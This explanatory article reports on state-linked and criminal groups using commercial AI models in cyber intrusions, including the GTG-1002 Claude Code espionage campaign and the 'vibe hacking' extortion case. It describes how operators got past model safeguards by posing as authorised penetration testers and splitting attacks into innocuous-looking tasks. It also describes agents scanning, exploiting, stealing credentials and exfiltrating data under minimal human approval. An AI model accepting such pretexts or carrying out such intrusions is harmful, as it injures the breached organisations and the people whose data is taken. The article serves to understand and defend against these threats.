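# State-sponsored use of commercial AI models in automated cyber operations

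## How a computer intrusion works and where a language model fits in

In state-sponsored use of commercial AI models in cyber operations, hacking groups working for a government break into computers with the help of language models that companies sell or publish for ordinary purposes, such as writing software. AI developers and security firms have reported such use since 2024. From 2025, some groups had a model carry out much of an intrusion. In the reported cases, the operators built or borrowed software around a model rather than retraining one, so the cases are hard to follow without knowing what the model does and what the software does. Investigators can seldom prove who employs a hacker, so "state-linked group" here means any group that they connect to a government with some stated or implied degree of confidence.

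### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers first choose a target, such as a ministry whose correspondence a foreign intelligence service wants to read. During reconnaissance, they list the machines the ministry exposes to the internet, the software on each, and the staff who might open a misleading email. They then look for a weakness, such as a flaw in out-of-date software or a reused password, and use it to gain access to a first machine, often one that doesn't interest them. From there they spread to other machines in the network, usually with passwords and keys they find along the way. Security specialists call this lateral movement. Once the attackers reach the mailboxes or databases they came for, they collect and sort the material and copy it out of the network, a step called exfiltration. Many also leave themselves a way back in.

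The defence company Lockheed Martin drew up a well-known version of this sequence, the seven-step "cyber kill chain". *What is the Cyber Kill Chain?*, a guide by the security vendor CrowdStrike, notes that advanced attackers spend significant time on surveillance and planning. Human attackers used to spend their hours on the stages where the work grows with the size of the target. Picking a ministry takes one decision, but it takes much longer to check hundreds of services for a flaw, try each stolen password on each internal system and read through a stolen database, and much of this labour is repetitive.

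*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives rough figures for how long the model and the human operator each worked. In one sequence, from the first scan to gaining a foothold and looking around inside, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Emptying a database took the model two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. These figures are illustrative and come from a single campaign. They measure how long the model ran, not how long a skilled person would have needed.

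The layout of the victim's network also affects how long an intrusion takes. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which an AI attacker, with nobody defending, took about four hours to take over a practice network modelled on a company. A military-grade network spanning two organisations took about 48 hours.

Attackers now use models at every stage of an intrusion. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted their behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The accounts had used AI for all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, from reconnaissance to final damage. The most common use was writing malware, at 67.3% of accounts, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites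 the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic chose accounts that it had enough detail to classify, so that percentage applies to them and not to misuse in general.

### Model, client, scaffold and server

Headlines of the form "Claude hacked a company" run together four things that can belong to four different parties.

The model is a set of trained parameters that turns text into more text. By itself, it cannot open a file or contact a website. The server is the computer that runs the model and answers requests. The client is the program on the user's machine that sends those requests, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The scaffold, also called a wrapper or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of tasks. A model is called an agent when it uses a scaffold to take an action, read the result and choose the next action. Sebastian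 Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* similarly describes the agent as a loop and the harness as the software that manages the loop's inputs and outputs.

Claude Code is both a client and a ready-made scaffold. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Users can add their own layers, such as a program that starts many sessions at once, tracks unfinished work and hands out the next task. When investigators write that a group "built a framework", they usually mean a layer of this kind.

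As a harmless example of how the parts fit together, suppose the owner of a small online bookshop asks Claude Code on her laptop to check whether her site runs outdated software. The steps below follow Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* for the design and *Data usage* for the data flows.

1. She types the request. So far it exists only on her laptop.
2. The client adds its standing instructions, her saved notes and information about the available tools, then sends the bundle to the provider, the company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. The provider now has her request, together with her account and the time. The bookshop's site has received nothing.
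3. The server runs the model on the bundle. The output is a short text asking for a tool, say one that checks which software version the site reports. The provider has this text too.
4. The client runs the tool on the laptop, after asking her permission if she has set it to do so. The site's log records a visit from her internet address. It looks like any other automated visit, with no sign that a model proposed it. The provider does not carry this traffic.
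5. The client adds the result to the conversation and sends it to the server, so the provider learns secondhand what the site returned. The model's next output asks for another check, and the cycle repeats until the output is a written report.

The provider can read the conversation about the work, but the site's operators can see only the work itself. The provider can't see what a script on the laptop does unless the script's output goes back to the model, which is one of several limits on what providers can know. This changes if she uses the web version of Claude Code, where the tools run on virtual machines that Anthropic manages and outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that keeps an audit log.

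Providers keep these conversations for a limited time. Anthropic normally keeps those of business customers for 30 days, though some large customers can arrange for no retention. It keeps consumers' conversations for 30 days, or for five years if they let the company use their data to improve its models. The records a provider holds about the use of its service (accounts, requests, outputs, timing, payment) are called telemetry, although Anthropic's documentation uses that word only for performance and usage measurements that contain no code. Providers also run misuse classifiers, automated systems that flag requests or accounts that look harmful.

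This description assumes a hosted model, which users can reach only through a provider's servers. The provider is not always the developer; for example, customers can reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own computers. Docker, a maker of software tools, documents how to connect Claude Code to an open-weight model on the user's own machine. The server in step 2 then belongs to the user, and no provider receives the requests.

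A client from one company can also run on a rival's model. *Integrate with Claude Code*, a guide from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, explains how to run Anthropic's client on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's service also accepts requests that name a Claude model and answers them with one of its own. Evidence that an attacker used Claude Code therefore does not show that the attacker used a Claude model. Anthropic would receive none of the model requests from a session run on DeepSeek's models, though by default the client's page-fetching tool would still send Anthropic the names of the sites to check against a blocklist.

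### Tools that testers and attackers share

The bookshop owner's agent needed a tool for inspecting websites, and somebody had to connect that tool to the model. Developers used to write a separate connection for every pairing. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a common standard instead. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a small program called an MCP server makes a tool or data source available, and any application that follows the standard can use it. (An MCP server is not the server that runs the model. It often sits on the user's own machine.)

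Anthropic gave the MCP standard to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software, in December 2025. By then it had more than 10,000 active servers and support in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). MCP is so widely used that finding it in an attacker's scaffold does very little to identify the attacker.

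The tools the model connects to are often just as ordinary. Companies pay specialists to try to break into their systems and report what they find, a service known as penetration testing. The testers scan networks, guess passwords and try known flaws, because they need to find the same weaknesses that real attackers would. Much of their software is free and open source. Anthropic found that the operators of the 2025 campaign relied overwhelmingly on such standard tools and put their own development effort into linking them to the model.

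The owner's permission separates a test from an attack, but the technical steps don't show whether it was given. If the bookshop belonged to someone else, the five steps above would look the same to the provider, apart from anything the user wrote about who owned the site. A misuse classifier that blocked every request to probe a website would also block security professionals, but if it accepted every claim of authorisation, attackers could get past it by lying.

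### Who did it, and how sure anyone is

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an operation, and for whom. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates it into three questions: which machine the attack came from, which person was at the keyboard, and which party bears ultimate responsibility. All three involve uncertain facts, and the last also raises legal and political issues. A model provider may be able to identify the account but not know whether its owner is an intelligence officer, a contractor or a freelancer.

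The wording of these judgements has a technical meaning that news reports tend to lose. ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, uses "likely" to describe the probability of an event and "high confidence" to describe the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. For example, it reports that the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that the Russian government wanted to help Donald Trump's chances in the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency agreed but had only moderate confidence.

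Security companies use the same words with their own definitions. Sophos' *Confidence assessment* says that high confidence generally requires consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources with few gaps, and warns that such judgements can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the September 2025 campaign. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* attributes it to a "likely China nexus" actor. Neither phrase describes the evidence. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official government attributions mention evidence and that few state a level of confidence.

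Analysts reach these judgements by comparing an operation's choice of victims, servers, tools and the attackers' habits with those seen in earlier operations. They also collect indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a server address or a file's fingerprint, that others can use to check whether they were attacked too. ORF America (2023) describes investigators using these traces to reconstruct an incident and match its methods to known groups.

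AI agents make that matching less reliable. In 20 trials on practice networks, Balassone and colleagues had agents running on one Claude model imitate five known state-linked groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. The agents began with the same techniques in every imitation. In the ten trials where they got deep into a network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that an individual with the right scaffold could pass for a state service.

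That claim goes further than the data. Part of the overlap is easy to produce because the profiles share common techniques such as scanning and password guessing. The agents also produced no custom malware or encrypted communications, which are among the clues analysts look for. The trials compared lists of techniques and did not test whether the agents would fool an experienced analyst. But real cases support the narrower point that skill is a poor guide to identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals and a politically motivated hacker who ran campaigns against many victims, work that until recently would have taken a team of skilled operators.

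AI providers' records are one of three main sources of evidence about intrusions run with AI. They are the best source on what the operators asked for, how fast the work went and how much of it they left to the model. They are weaker on what happened inside the victim's network, because the provider knows of it only through the conversation, and model output can be false. Anthropic said that in its 2025 investigation it could see only the use of Claude, and that Claude's output sometimes included claims of having obtained passwords that did not work.

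Incident response, the investigation of a break-in on the victim's own machines, fills much of that gap. Responders can establish which systems the attackers entered and what they took, and can publish indicators of compromise for others to check. They usually cannot see the model, for the same reason that the bookshop's log recorded only a visit. They may infer automation from the speed of the attack, but they cannot tell from speed which model the attackers used.

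Attackers sometimes leave one of their own servers open to the internet, and outsiders find tools, logs and stolen files on it. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French-speaking criminal who exposed the address of his staging machine and access keys for several of his accounts. An exposed server can contain the scaffold itself, and it is the only one of the three kinds of evidence that can let investigators compare the operator's instructions with the resulting attack without help from the provider or the victim. But such finds depend on luck and include only what was on that machine, and someone may have planted the material to mislead investigators.

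## Disclosures from February 2024 to August 2025: from advice to hands-on use

Almost all the early public information about how state-linked groups use commercial models comes from the companies that ran the models. The first disclosures, in February 2024, described hackers who used ChatGPT much as office workers did. By August 2025, disclosures also described a criminal whose AI agent was breaking into networks, and a Chinese operator who had used Claude for nine months while attacking Vietnamese organisations.

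These cases can be ranked by how much of the work the model did. At the low end, the model answers questions and a person decides what to do with the answers. Further up, the model writes code, which a person tests and runs elsewhere. At the high end, the model acts as an agent in a live network, and its scaffold runs commands on the victim's machines. The ranking does not measure harm, because a group can do a lot of damage with one well-translated email and an agent can search a network and find nothing.

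### Five groups in February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups. Microsoft was then tracking more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them tied to states, and knew many of the servers and online identities they used. It shared the activity it saw from those servers with OpenAI, which used this to find the same groups among its users. The requests alone would often not have revealed the groups, because most were for ordinary things.

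Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft ties to Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence, asked the models for help with simple scripts and for information about satellite communications and radar imaging, which may be relevant to the war in Ukraine. The North Korean group Emerald Sleet had been posing as universities and charities to get information from foreign experts on North Korea. It asked the models to identify such experts, explain publicly known software flaws and draft what looked like spear-phishing emails, which are deceptive messages tailored to particular people.

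Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, also used the models to write phishing emails. One was made to look as if it came from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. The group asked the models for code snippets and for ways to avoid detection on a machine it had already broken into.

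The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon, whose usual targets include governments and universities in Taiwan, Thailand and Mongolia, asked for help with scripts, translation and security tools. It also asked about commands that attackers use once inside a network. Salmon Typhoon has a history of attacking US defence contractors, but during 2023 it mostly used the models like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable people and other hacking groups. The model refused when the group asked for apparently malicious code.

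Microsoft found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored, and no particularly new techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described the models' help with malicious tasks as "limited, incremental". That wording came from earlier tests with outside security experts, who found that GPT-4 added little to what people could already do with public non-AI tools. The five groups' behaviour was consistent with the test results but could not confirm them, because the companies saw little of what the groups did beyond their exchanges with the models. On the scale, nearly all of this use was answering questions, with some basic code.

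### More disclosures with similar conclusions

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published that October, reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. A year later, the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put the total since February 2024 at over 40. Both totals include more than hacking groups. Most case studies in the October 2024 report concern propaganda, spam and similar deception, and only three concern cyber operations.

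Outside tips led OpenAI to those three. In May 2024 a source warned OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a group OpenAI suspects is based in China, was sending OpenAI employees emails with malicious attachments. OpenAI examined the servers behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts that used them. The accounts' users had asked about software flaws, ways into a well-known carmaker's systems and topics that might tempt government employees to open a message.

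CyberAv3ngers, which public reporting links to the Revolutionary Guard, specialises in attacking the controllers that run water and power plants. Its earlier attacks hit a water authority in Pennsylvania and cut off water services in part of Ireland for two days. The group asked ChatGPT about factory-set passwords and industrial equipment in Jordan. It could have found much of this information with a search engine. OpenAI did not connect ChatGPT to either attack.

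The Iranian group STORM-0817 made more hands-on use of ChatGPT, debugging Android spyware and a tool for collecting details of people's Instagram followers. It seems to have tried out the Instagram tool on an Iranian journalist who criticises the government. Because the group pasted in unfinished code, OpenAI learned about the spyware before it was fully working and could publish the address of a server the group had used for testing.

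Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a study of the Gemini web app published in January, covered many more groups. Google matched technical traces of groups it already tracked to activity on its services, and used analysts and a language model to review the groups' prompts. It found groups from more than 20 countries, including over 20 Chinese groups, over 10 Iranian, nine North Korean and three Russian. The Iranian groups used Gemini most. APT42 alone accounted for more than 30% of the use by Iranian hacking groups, and much of its activity supported phishing campaigns.

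The Chinese groups' requests to Gemini resembled those of an IT administrator. Many concerned what to do after the first break-in, such as lateral movement and exfiltration, so Gemini may have been helping with intrusions already under way, although a person still had to apply its answers in the victim's network. Google distinguished between using a model to speed up a campaign and telling an agent to take a malicious action itself, and reported that the overwhelming majority of the use it saw was of the first kind. It concluded that the groups were becoming more productive but not yet developing new capabilities. Gemini refused the more openly malicious requests, and the groups' crude attempts to get around its safeguards failed.

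Google could not explain why it saw so little Russian use. Russian groups may have avoided an American service for fear of monitoring, preferred another Western model, used Russian products, or run models on their own machines. The study's other findings are uncertain too, because a provider can count only the groups it recognises on its own service. Iran's first place on Gemini, for example, may not hold for AI use in general.

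A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) illustrates what providers can miss. Operators whose accounts probably originated in China used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a social media surveillance tool. According to the pitches, the tool reported on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The code was mostly written to use a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI could read the code pasted into ChatGPT, but it could not tell whether or where anyone had used the tool.

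OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases, four of them likely Chinese in origin. One case involved accounts that shared infrastructure with the Chinese groups Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. Most of the users' requests were familiar: changes to scanning scripts, help setting up servers, and public information about US Special Operations Command and military satellite links. Some users were also installing open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, on their own machines.

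One of these users was researching how to have models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, run a penetration test as agents, starting from scan results. OpenAI reported research and some script-writing but did not indicate that anyone had used the result against a victim. Still, the case shows someone in a state-linked cluster working towards a model that acts in a live network, two months before Anthropic described a criminal who already had one.

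OpenAI again found no evidence that its models had given these groups new capabilities. It reached the same view in October 2025, writing that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. Many requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, fell into what it called a "gray zone", where only the wider pattern of behaviour separates an attacker from an ordinary user.

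These reports repeatedly assessed whether a model had given attackers something they could not have found elsewhere. This is a fair test of whether a model reveals dangerous knowledge, but it does not measure how much labour the model saves. By this test, an agent that used only well-known techniques to do a team's week of work in an afternoon would count as supplying nothing new. Google (2025) described attackers using malware that calls models while it runs, yet in a later report on the last months of 2025, Google still had not seen state groups achieve breakthrough capabilities.

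The test also depends on the user's skill, since public instructions are of little use to someone who cannot follow them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes North Koreans who use false identities to get remote programming jobs and send their pay to the regime. North Korea used to spend years training such workers. The ones Anthropic observed seemed unable to write code, or even a professional email, without Claude, and about 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. This was employment fraud rather than hacking, but Claude seems to have given a state programme skills that its staff lacked. Anthropic inferred the lack of skill from the workers' requests, which are imperfect evidence because competent programmers also hand simple tasks to a model.

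### The "vibe hacking" extortion operation

The main case in Anthropic's August report had no known link to a state. A criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", which means describing a program to a model and letting it write the code.

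The operator gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that set out preferred methods and presented the work as authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses and sorted the results by country. During the break-ins, it mapped networks, identified the important machines and collected passwords. It also wrote malware disguised to get past antivirus software, and tried other disguises when the first ones failed.

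After the theft, the agent sorted the stolen material, which included patient records, bank details and export-controlled defence documents. It used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote each victim a ransom note with a deadline of two or three days. The operator relied on the threat of exposure rather than locking the victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do. Demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin according to one passage of the report, and occasionally exceeded $500,000 according to another. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

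It is harder to tell how much the human did. Anthropic writes that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. But in its stage-by-stage account, it describes the model's part in the break-ins as "real-time assistance" and "guidance", which could also describe an adviser's role. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, made the strongest claim, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Anthropic gives no figures for how long the operator and the model each worked, or for how often the operator intervened.

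The evidence suggests that a human chose the goal, supplied the playbook and directed an agent that did much of the hands-on work. The case ranks at the top of the scale because Claude Code acted on victims' networks itself, rather than only writing tools for someone else to run there. The case doesn't show that the agent could have worked without human direction. Klein said the job would otherwise have needed perhaps a team of sophisticated attackers, though this was his judgement rather than a measured comparison.

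Anyone can subscribe to Claude Code, so a government's hackers could have used it in the same way. The following month, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, the campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

### The campaign against Vietnamese targets

The same report describes, in a single page, a Chinese operator who used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. The operator appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to collect intelligence.

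Claude helped with 12 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. It wrote tools for scanning Vietnamese networks and breaking into websites, improved the operator's password guessing, and helped the operator gain higher privileges on machines. It also analysed the scan results and helped to plan lateral movement. The count of 12 tactics shows how widely the operator used Claude, but it is weak evidence of how much work the operator handed over. A model that only gave advice at every stage of an attack could reach the same total as an agent that carried out every stage.

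Anthropic describes Claude's role as "technical advisor, code developer, security analyst, and operational consultant", all of which involve answering questions or writing code. The account does not describe Claude operating inside a Vietnamese network, so the operator with the apparent state link made less hands-on use of Claude than the extortionist did. The operator was also skilled in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, and might have broken in without help. Anthropic does not estimate how much difference Claude made.

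The attribution rests on the operator's methods, use of Chinese and choice of targets, which matched China's interests in Southeast Asia. Anthropic calls these characteristics "consistent with Chinese APT operations". (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a capable, usually government-backed hacking group.) Anthropic does not name a known group or say how confident it is. The language and targets narrow the possibilities but do not establish who the operator worked for.

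Anthropic found the operator through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts search for suspicious activity instead of waiting for an automatic alert. By contrast, automated checks caught a North Korean group that opened four accounts on 22 October 2024. The checks banned two of the accounts before they had sent any requests, and the group abandoned the others. But the group was easier to detect because it had used internet addresses that researchers had already linked to North Korea. Its campaign, which tricks software developers with fake job offers, continued after the ban and went on to compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside research.

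### What the companies published and withheld

The table places the main disclosures on the scale and sets out what outsiders had to go on.

| Disclosure | Most the model did | Evidence published | Evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, February 2024 | Answered questions, wrote simple scripts | Names of the groups, subjects of their requests | Number of accounts, sample conversations |
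| OpenAI, October 2024 | Wrote and debugged code, including spyware | Summaries of requests, server details for one group | Who supplied the tips |
| Google, January 2025 | Answered questions, wrote code | Number of groups by country, subjects of their requests | Number of accounts and requests |
| OpenAI, June 2025 (Chinese groups) | Wrote code; one user researched building an agent | Summaries of requests | Indicators of compromise, which went only to industry partners |
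| Anthropic, August 2025 (extortion) | Acted in live networks | Account of each stage, simulated examples | Victims' names, real conversations |
| Anthropic, August 2025 (Vietnam) | Answered questions, wrote code | Sectors, tactics, reasons for the link to China | Dates, victims' names, indicators of compromise |

Anthropic illustrates the strongest claim in the table, that a model acted in live networks, with ransom notes and attack summaries that it wrote for the report and labels as simulated. Readers can't judge from these examples how well the agent worked, how often it failed or how much correction it needed. There are good reasons not to publish real conversations, since they could expose victims and teach other criminals.

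Providers can release enough evidence for others to check their findings without publishing whole conversations. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI described accounts with a possible North Korean link that were used to debug code. The code contained previously unknown web addresses from which the attackers planned to deliver malware. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security companies' products now detect the malware files.

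The best corroboration came in October 2025, when OpenAI banned Chinese-language accounts that were writing phishing emails and working on malware. Two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described a group with matching activity, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. At least one email address used to open a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages, and some of the users' code overlapped with malware the firms had analysed.

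Outsiders could not make that kind of comparison for the Vietnam campaign. Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities, but its public account included no server addresses or malware samples that a Vietnamese telecoms company could look for in its own network.

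## The September 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, a few weeks after publishing the extortion and Vietnam cases, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002. The group was using the tool to break into companies and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention.

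Like the Vietnam operator, GTG-1002 had an apparent link to a state. It also used an agent inside victims' networks, as the extortionist had, but left more of the work to the model. Anthropic wrote in November that humans in the extortion case had remained "very much in the loop", a more modest description than the one Jacob Klein gave in August, when he called it "end-to-end".

### About 30 targets and as many as four break-ins

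The group targeted roughly 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that there were up to four, and that the group stole sensitive information in some of them.

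Anthropic did not name any victims. It said the US government was not among those breached, but would not comment on whether the group had tried to breach it. Some coverage did not clearly distinguish targets from victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by reporting breaches at 30 or more organisations, though it is otherwise careful about the limits of the automation.

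The confirmed attacks began no earlier than about the start of September. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified to Congress in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing transcript, 2026).

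Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the campaign had spread. It closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It announced its findings on 13 November, writing that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic gave several reasons for linking the group to the Chinese state. Graham testified that the operators reached Claude through a sophisticated network that hid their location, that their targets matched China's known targets, and that they kept Chinese office hours, including lunch breaks. Klein told CyberScoop that the operators took weekends off and appeared to stop work during a Chinese holiday. He also said that their infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state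 groups, and that he could not disclose all the evidence.

Working office hours suggests a time zone and a salaried workforce, but a private contractor may keep the same hours as a ministry. The overlap with earlier groups would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that China opposes all cyberattacks, and accused the US of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" it.

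### The software around Claude Code

By default, Claude Code asks its user before it edits a file or runs a command. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of AI agents in use, notes that users can also let it take many steps without asking. GTG-1002's operators can't have approved every step themselves, because at the peak Claude was handling several requests a second. They approved the moves from one stage of an attack to the next, and wrote software to manage the work in between.

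This framework, as Anthropic calls it, divided the work among Claude Code sessions. Some acted as orchestrators, which broke an attack into small jobs such as scanning for weaknesses, checking a password or extracting data. Others, called sub-agents, each did one of these jobs and returned the result. Many sessions could run at once, so the group could work on several targets in parallel.

The framework also connected the sessions to tools through MCP servers. One server let Claude run commands on machines the operators set up for penetration testing. Another controlled a web browser, which Claude used to examine the targets' websites. Others connected Claude to software for finding flaws in code, testing whether a suspected flaw was real, and detecting signals that an attack had worked.

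Most of the tools behind these servers were ordinary penetration-testing software, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. Claude wrote some attack code for the flaws it found, but Graham testified that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. Defenders therefore already had ways to detect much of what Claude did, but they would have had less time to react and perhaps more incidents to handle at once.

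Finally, the framework kept a record of each attack, storing what Claude had found, tracking the stage the attack had reached and combining results from many sessions. A model has no information from earlier sessions unless the scaffold supplies it, and a break-in that lasts for days produces far more material than one session can hold. The framework could give a new session the information it needed, so work on a target could stop and resume days later without an operator having to reconstruct what had happened.

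It is unclear how much of the planning Claude did. Anthropic describes Claude in one passage as the orchestration system that broke attacks into tasks, and in the next as an "execution engine" inside a larger system, whose own logic tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase. Both could be true if Claude planned the tasks within each phase and an ordinary program managed the order of the phases. Programs that work through a fixed list of stages already existed, so the campaign's novelty depends partly on how much Claude decided on its own. Anthropic published a simplified diagram of the attack framework but not its code or logs.

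Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took the most human work. Once it existed, an operator entered a target and clicked a button. Most of the labour therefore came before the first attack, and each further target required relatively little.

Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available attack frameworks reproduced much of the same scaffold, according to the report, so other attackers had much less to build.

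### What Claude did and what people approved

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People did nearly all the work in the first phase, choosing the targets. Operators entered the target organisations into the framework, which started Claude on reconnaissance against several of them at once. The operators got past Claude's safeguards at this point by posing as authorised security testers and splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

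In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude listed the systems that each target exposed to the internet, studied how users logged in to them and looked for weaknesses. It kept the findings for each target separate. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the victim's internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. It could only have done this after getting in, so the phases evidently overlapped. Claude did not need approval for individual steps, but an operator had to review its list of findings before it went further.

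In the third phase, Claude looked for flaws in the systems on its list, researched how to exploit them, and wrote and tested attack code. It then wrote a report for the operator, who decided whether to go ahead. Once the operator approved, Claude used the flaw to gain a foothold in the network and began to explore it.

This approval came quite late. In Anthropic's example, Claude had tested its attack code and confirmed that it worked before the operator reviewed anything or decided whether to use it. From a defender's perspective, the attack would already have begun, because the target's systems had by then received scans, and probably test attacks, that no one had individually approved.

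In the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and other credentials from the systems it could reach and tried them on other systems. It worked out which systems each credential opened and how much access it gave, and used the results to map the network and move further into it.

Anthropic describes human approval of lateral movement in two ways. In its overview, it says operators approved the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. In its account of the phase itself, it says they reviewed the credentials and authorised access only when it was to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second description is accurate, Claude could have spread through much of a network without human approval. Anthropic does not explain how the framework decided which systems were sensitive.

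Claude worked most independently in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, it searched databases and other systems, extracted data, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. A group that uses AI to review stolen material can steal from more organizations.

Anthropic lists the steps Claude took to extract data from one database. It logged in with stolen credentials, worked out how the database was organised, and copied account details and hashed passwords. It identified the accounts with the highest privileges, created a new account to keep its access, and downloaded the results. Then it sorted the material and wrote a summary. The operator reviewed the findings and approved the final list of data to take.

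Claude had already downloaded the data when the operator gave that approval. Anthropic writes that the data went to a "local system", which could mean a machine inside the victim's network or one belonging to the operators. MITRE's catalogue entry, which draws on Anthropic's account, describes Claude storing data on local systems before exfiltration. If that is right, the approval controlled what left the network, but if the machine belonged to the operators, the data had already left. The example doesn't include a separate approval for the new account, though the account would have been useful to the group even if the operator had decided to take no data.

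The sixth phase, documentation, ran throughout the campaign and needed no approval. Claude kept organised notes on the systems it found, the credentials and data it collected, the methods it used and the progress of each attack. The notes let the operators resume an interrupted attack or hand it to a colleague.

Anthropic writes that once the group had the intelligence it wanted, it passed its access to other teams for longer-term operations, but Anthropic does not describe its evidence for this. Closing the group's Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks. Someone would have had to find and close each way in, which may be why Anthropic's warnings to the affected organisations mattered more to them than the account bans.

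Anthropic estimates that each attack needed a person at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points". Klein told The Wall Street Journal that at these points the operator might tell Claude to continue or stop, thank it for the information, or question a result that did not look right. The operators left individual actions to Claude but made the decisions with the largest consequences themselves, such as whether to break in and what to take.

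### How much of the work people did

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. Readers can check what those percentages might mean against the times Anthropic gives for a break-in and for emptying a database.

For the break-in, the human share of the total time could have been anywhere from about 0.8% to about 14.3%. The low figure comes from the operator's shortest time and Claude's longest (2 minutes out of 242), and the high figure comes from the reverse (10 minutes out of 70). The table gives the range for both examples, assuming that the operator and Claude did not work at the same time.

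| | Breaking in | Emptying a database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's working time | 1–4 hours | 2–6 hours |
| Operator's working time | 2–10 minutes | 5–20 minutes |
| Smallest human share | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Largest human share | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Human share if both times are at their shortest | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Human share if both times are at their longest | 4.0% | 5.3% |

The human share of the time is therefore between about 1% and 14%. The low figure assumes a quick review of a long run, and the high figure a slow review of a short one. If longer runs took longer to review, the share would have been about 3% to 5%. At that rate, one operator could in principle have supervised 18 to 30 runs at once, if no two needed attention at the same moment.

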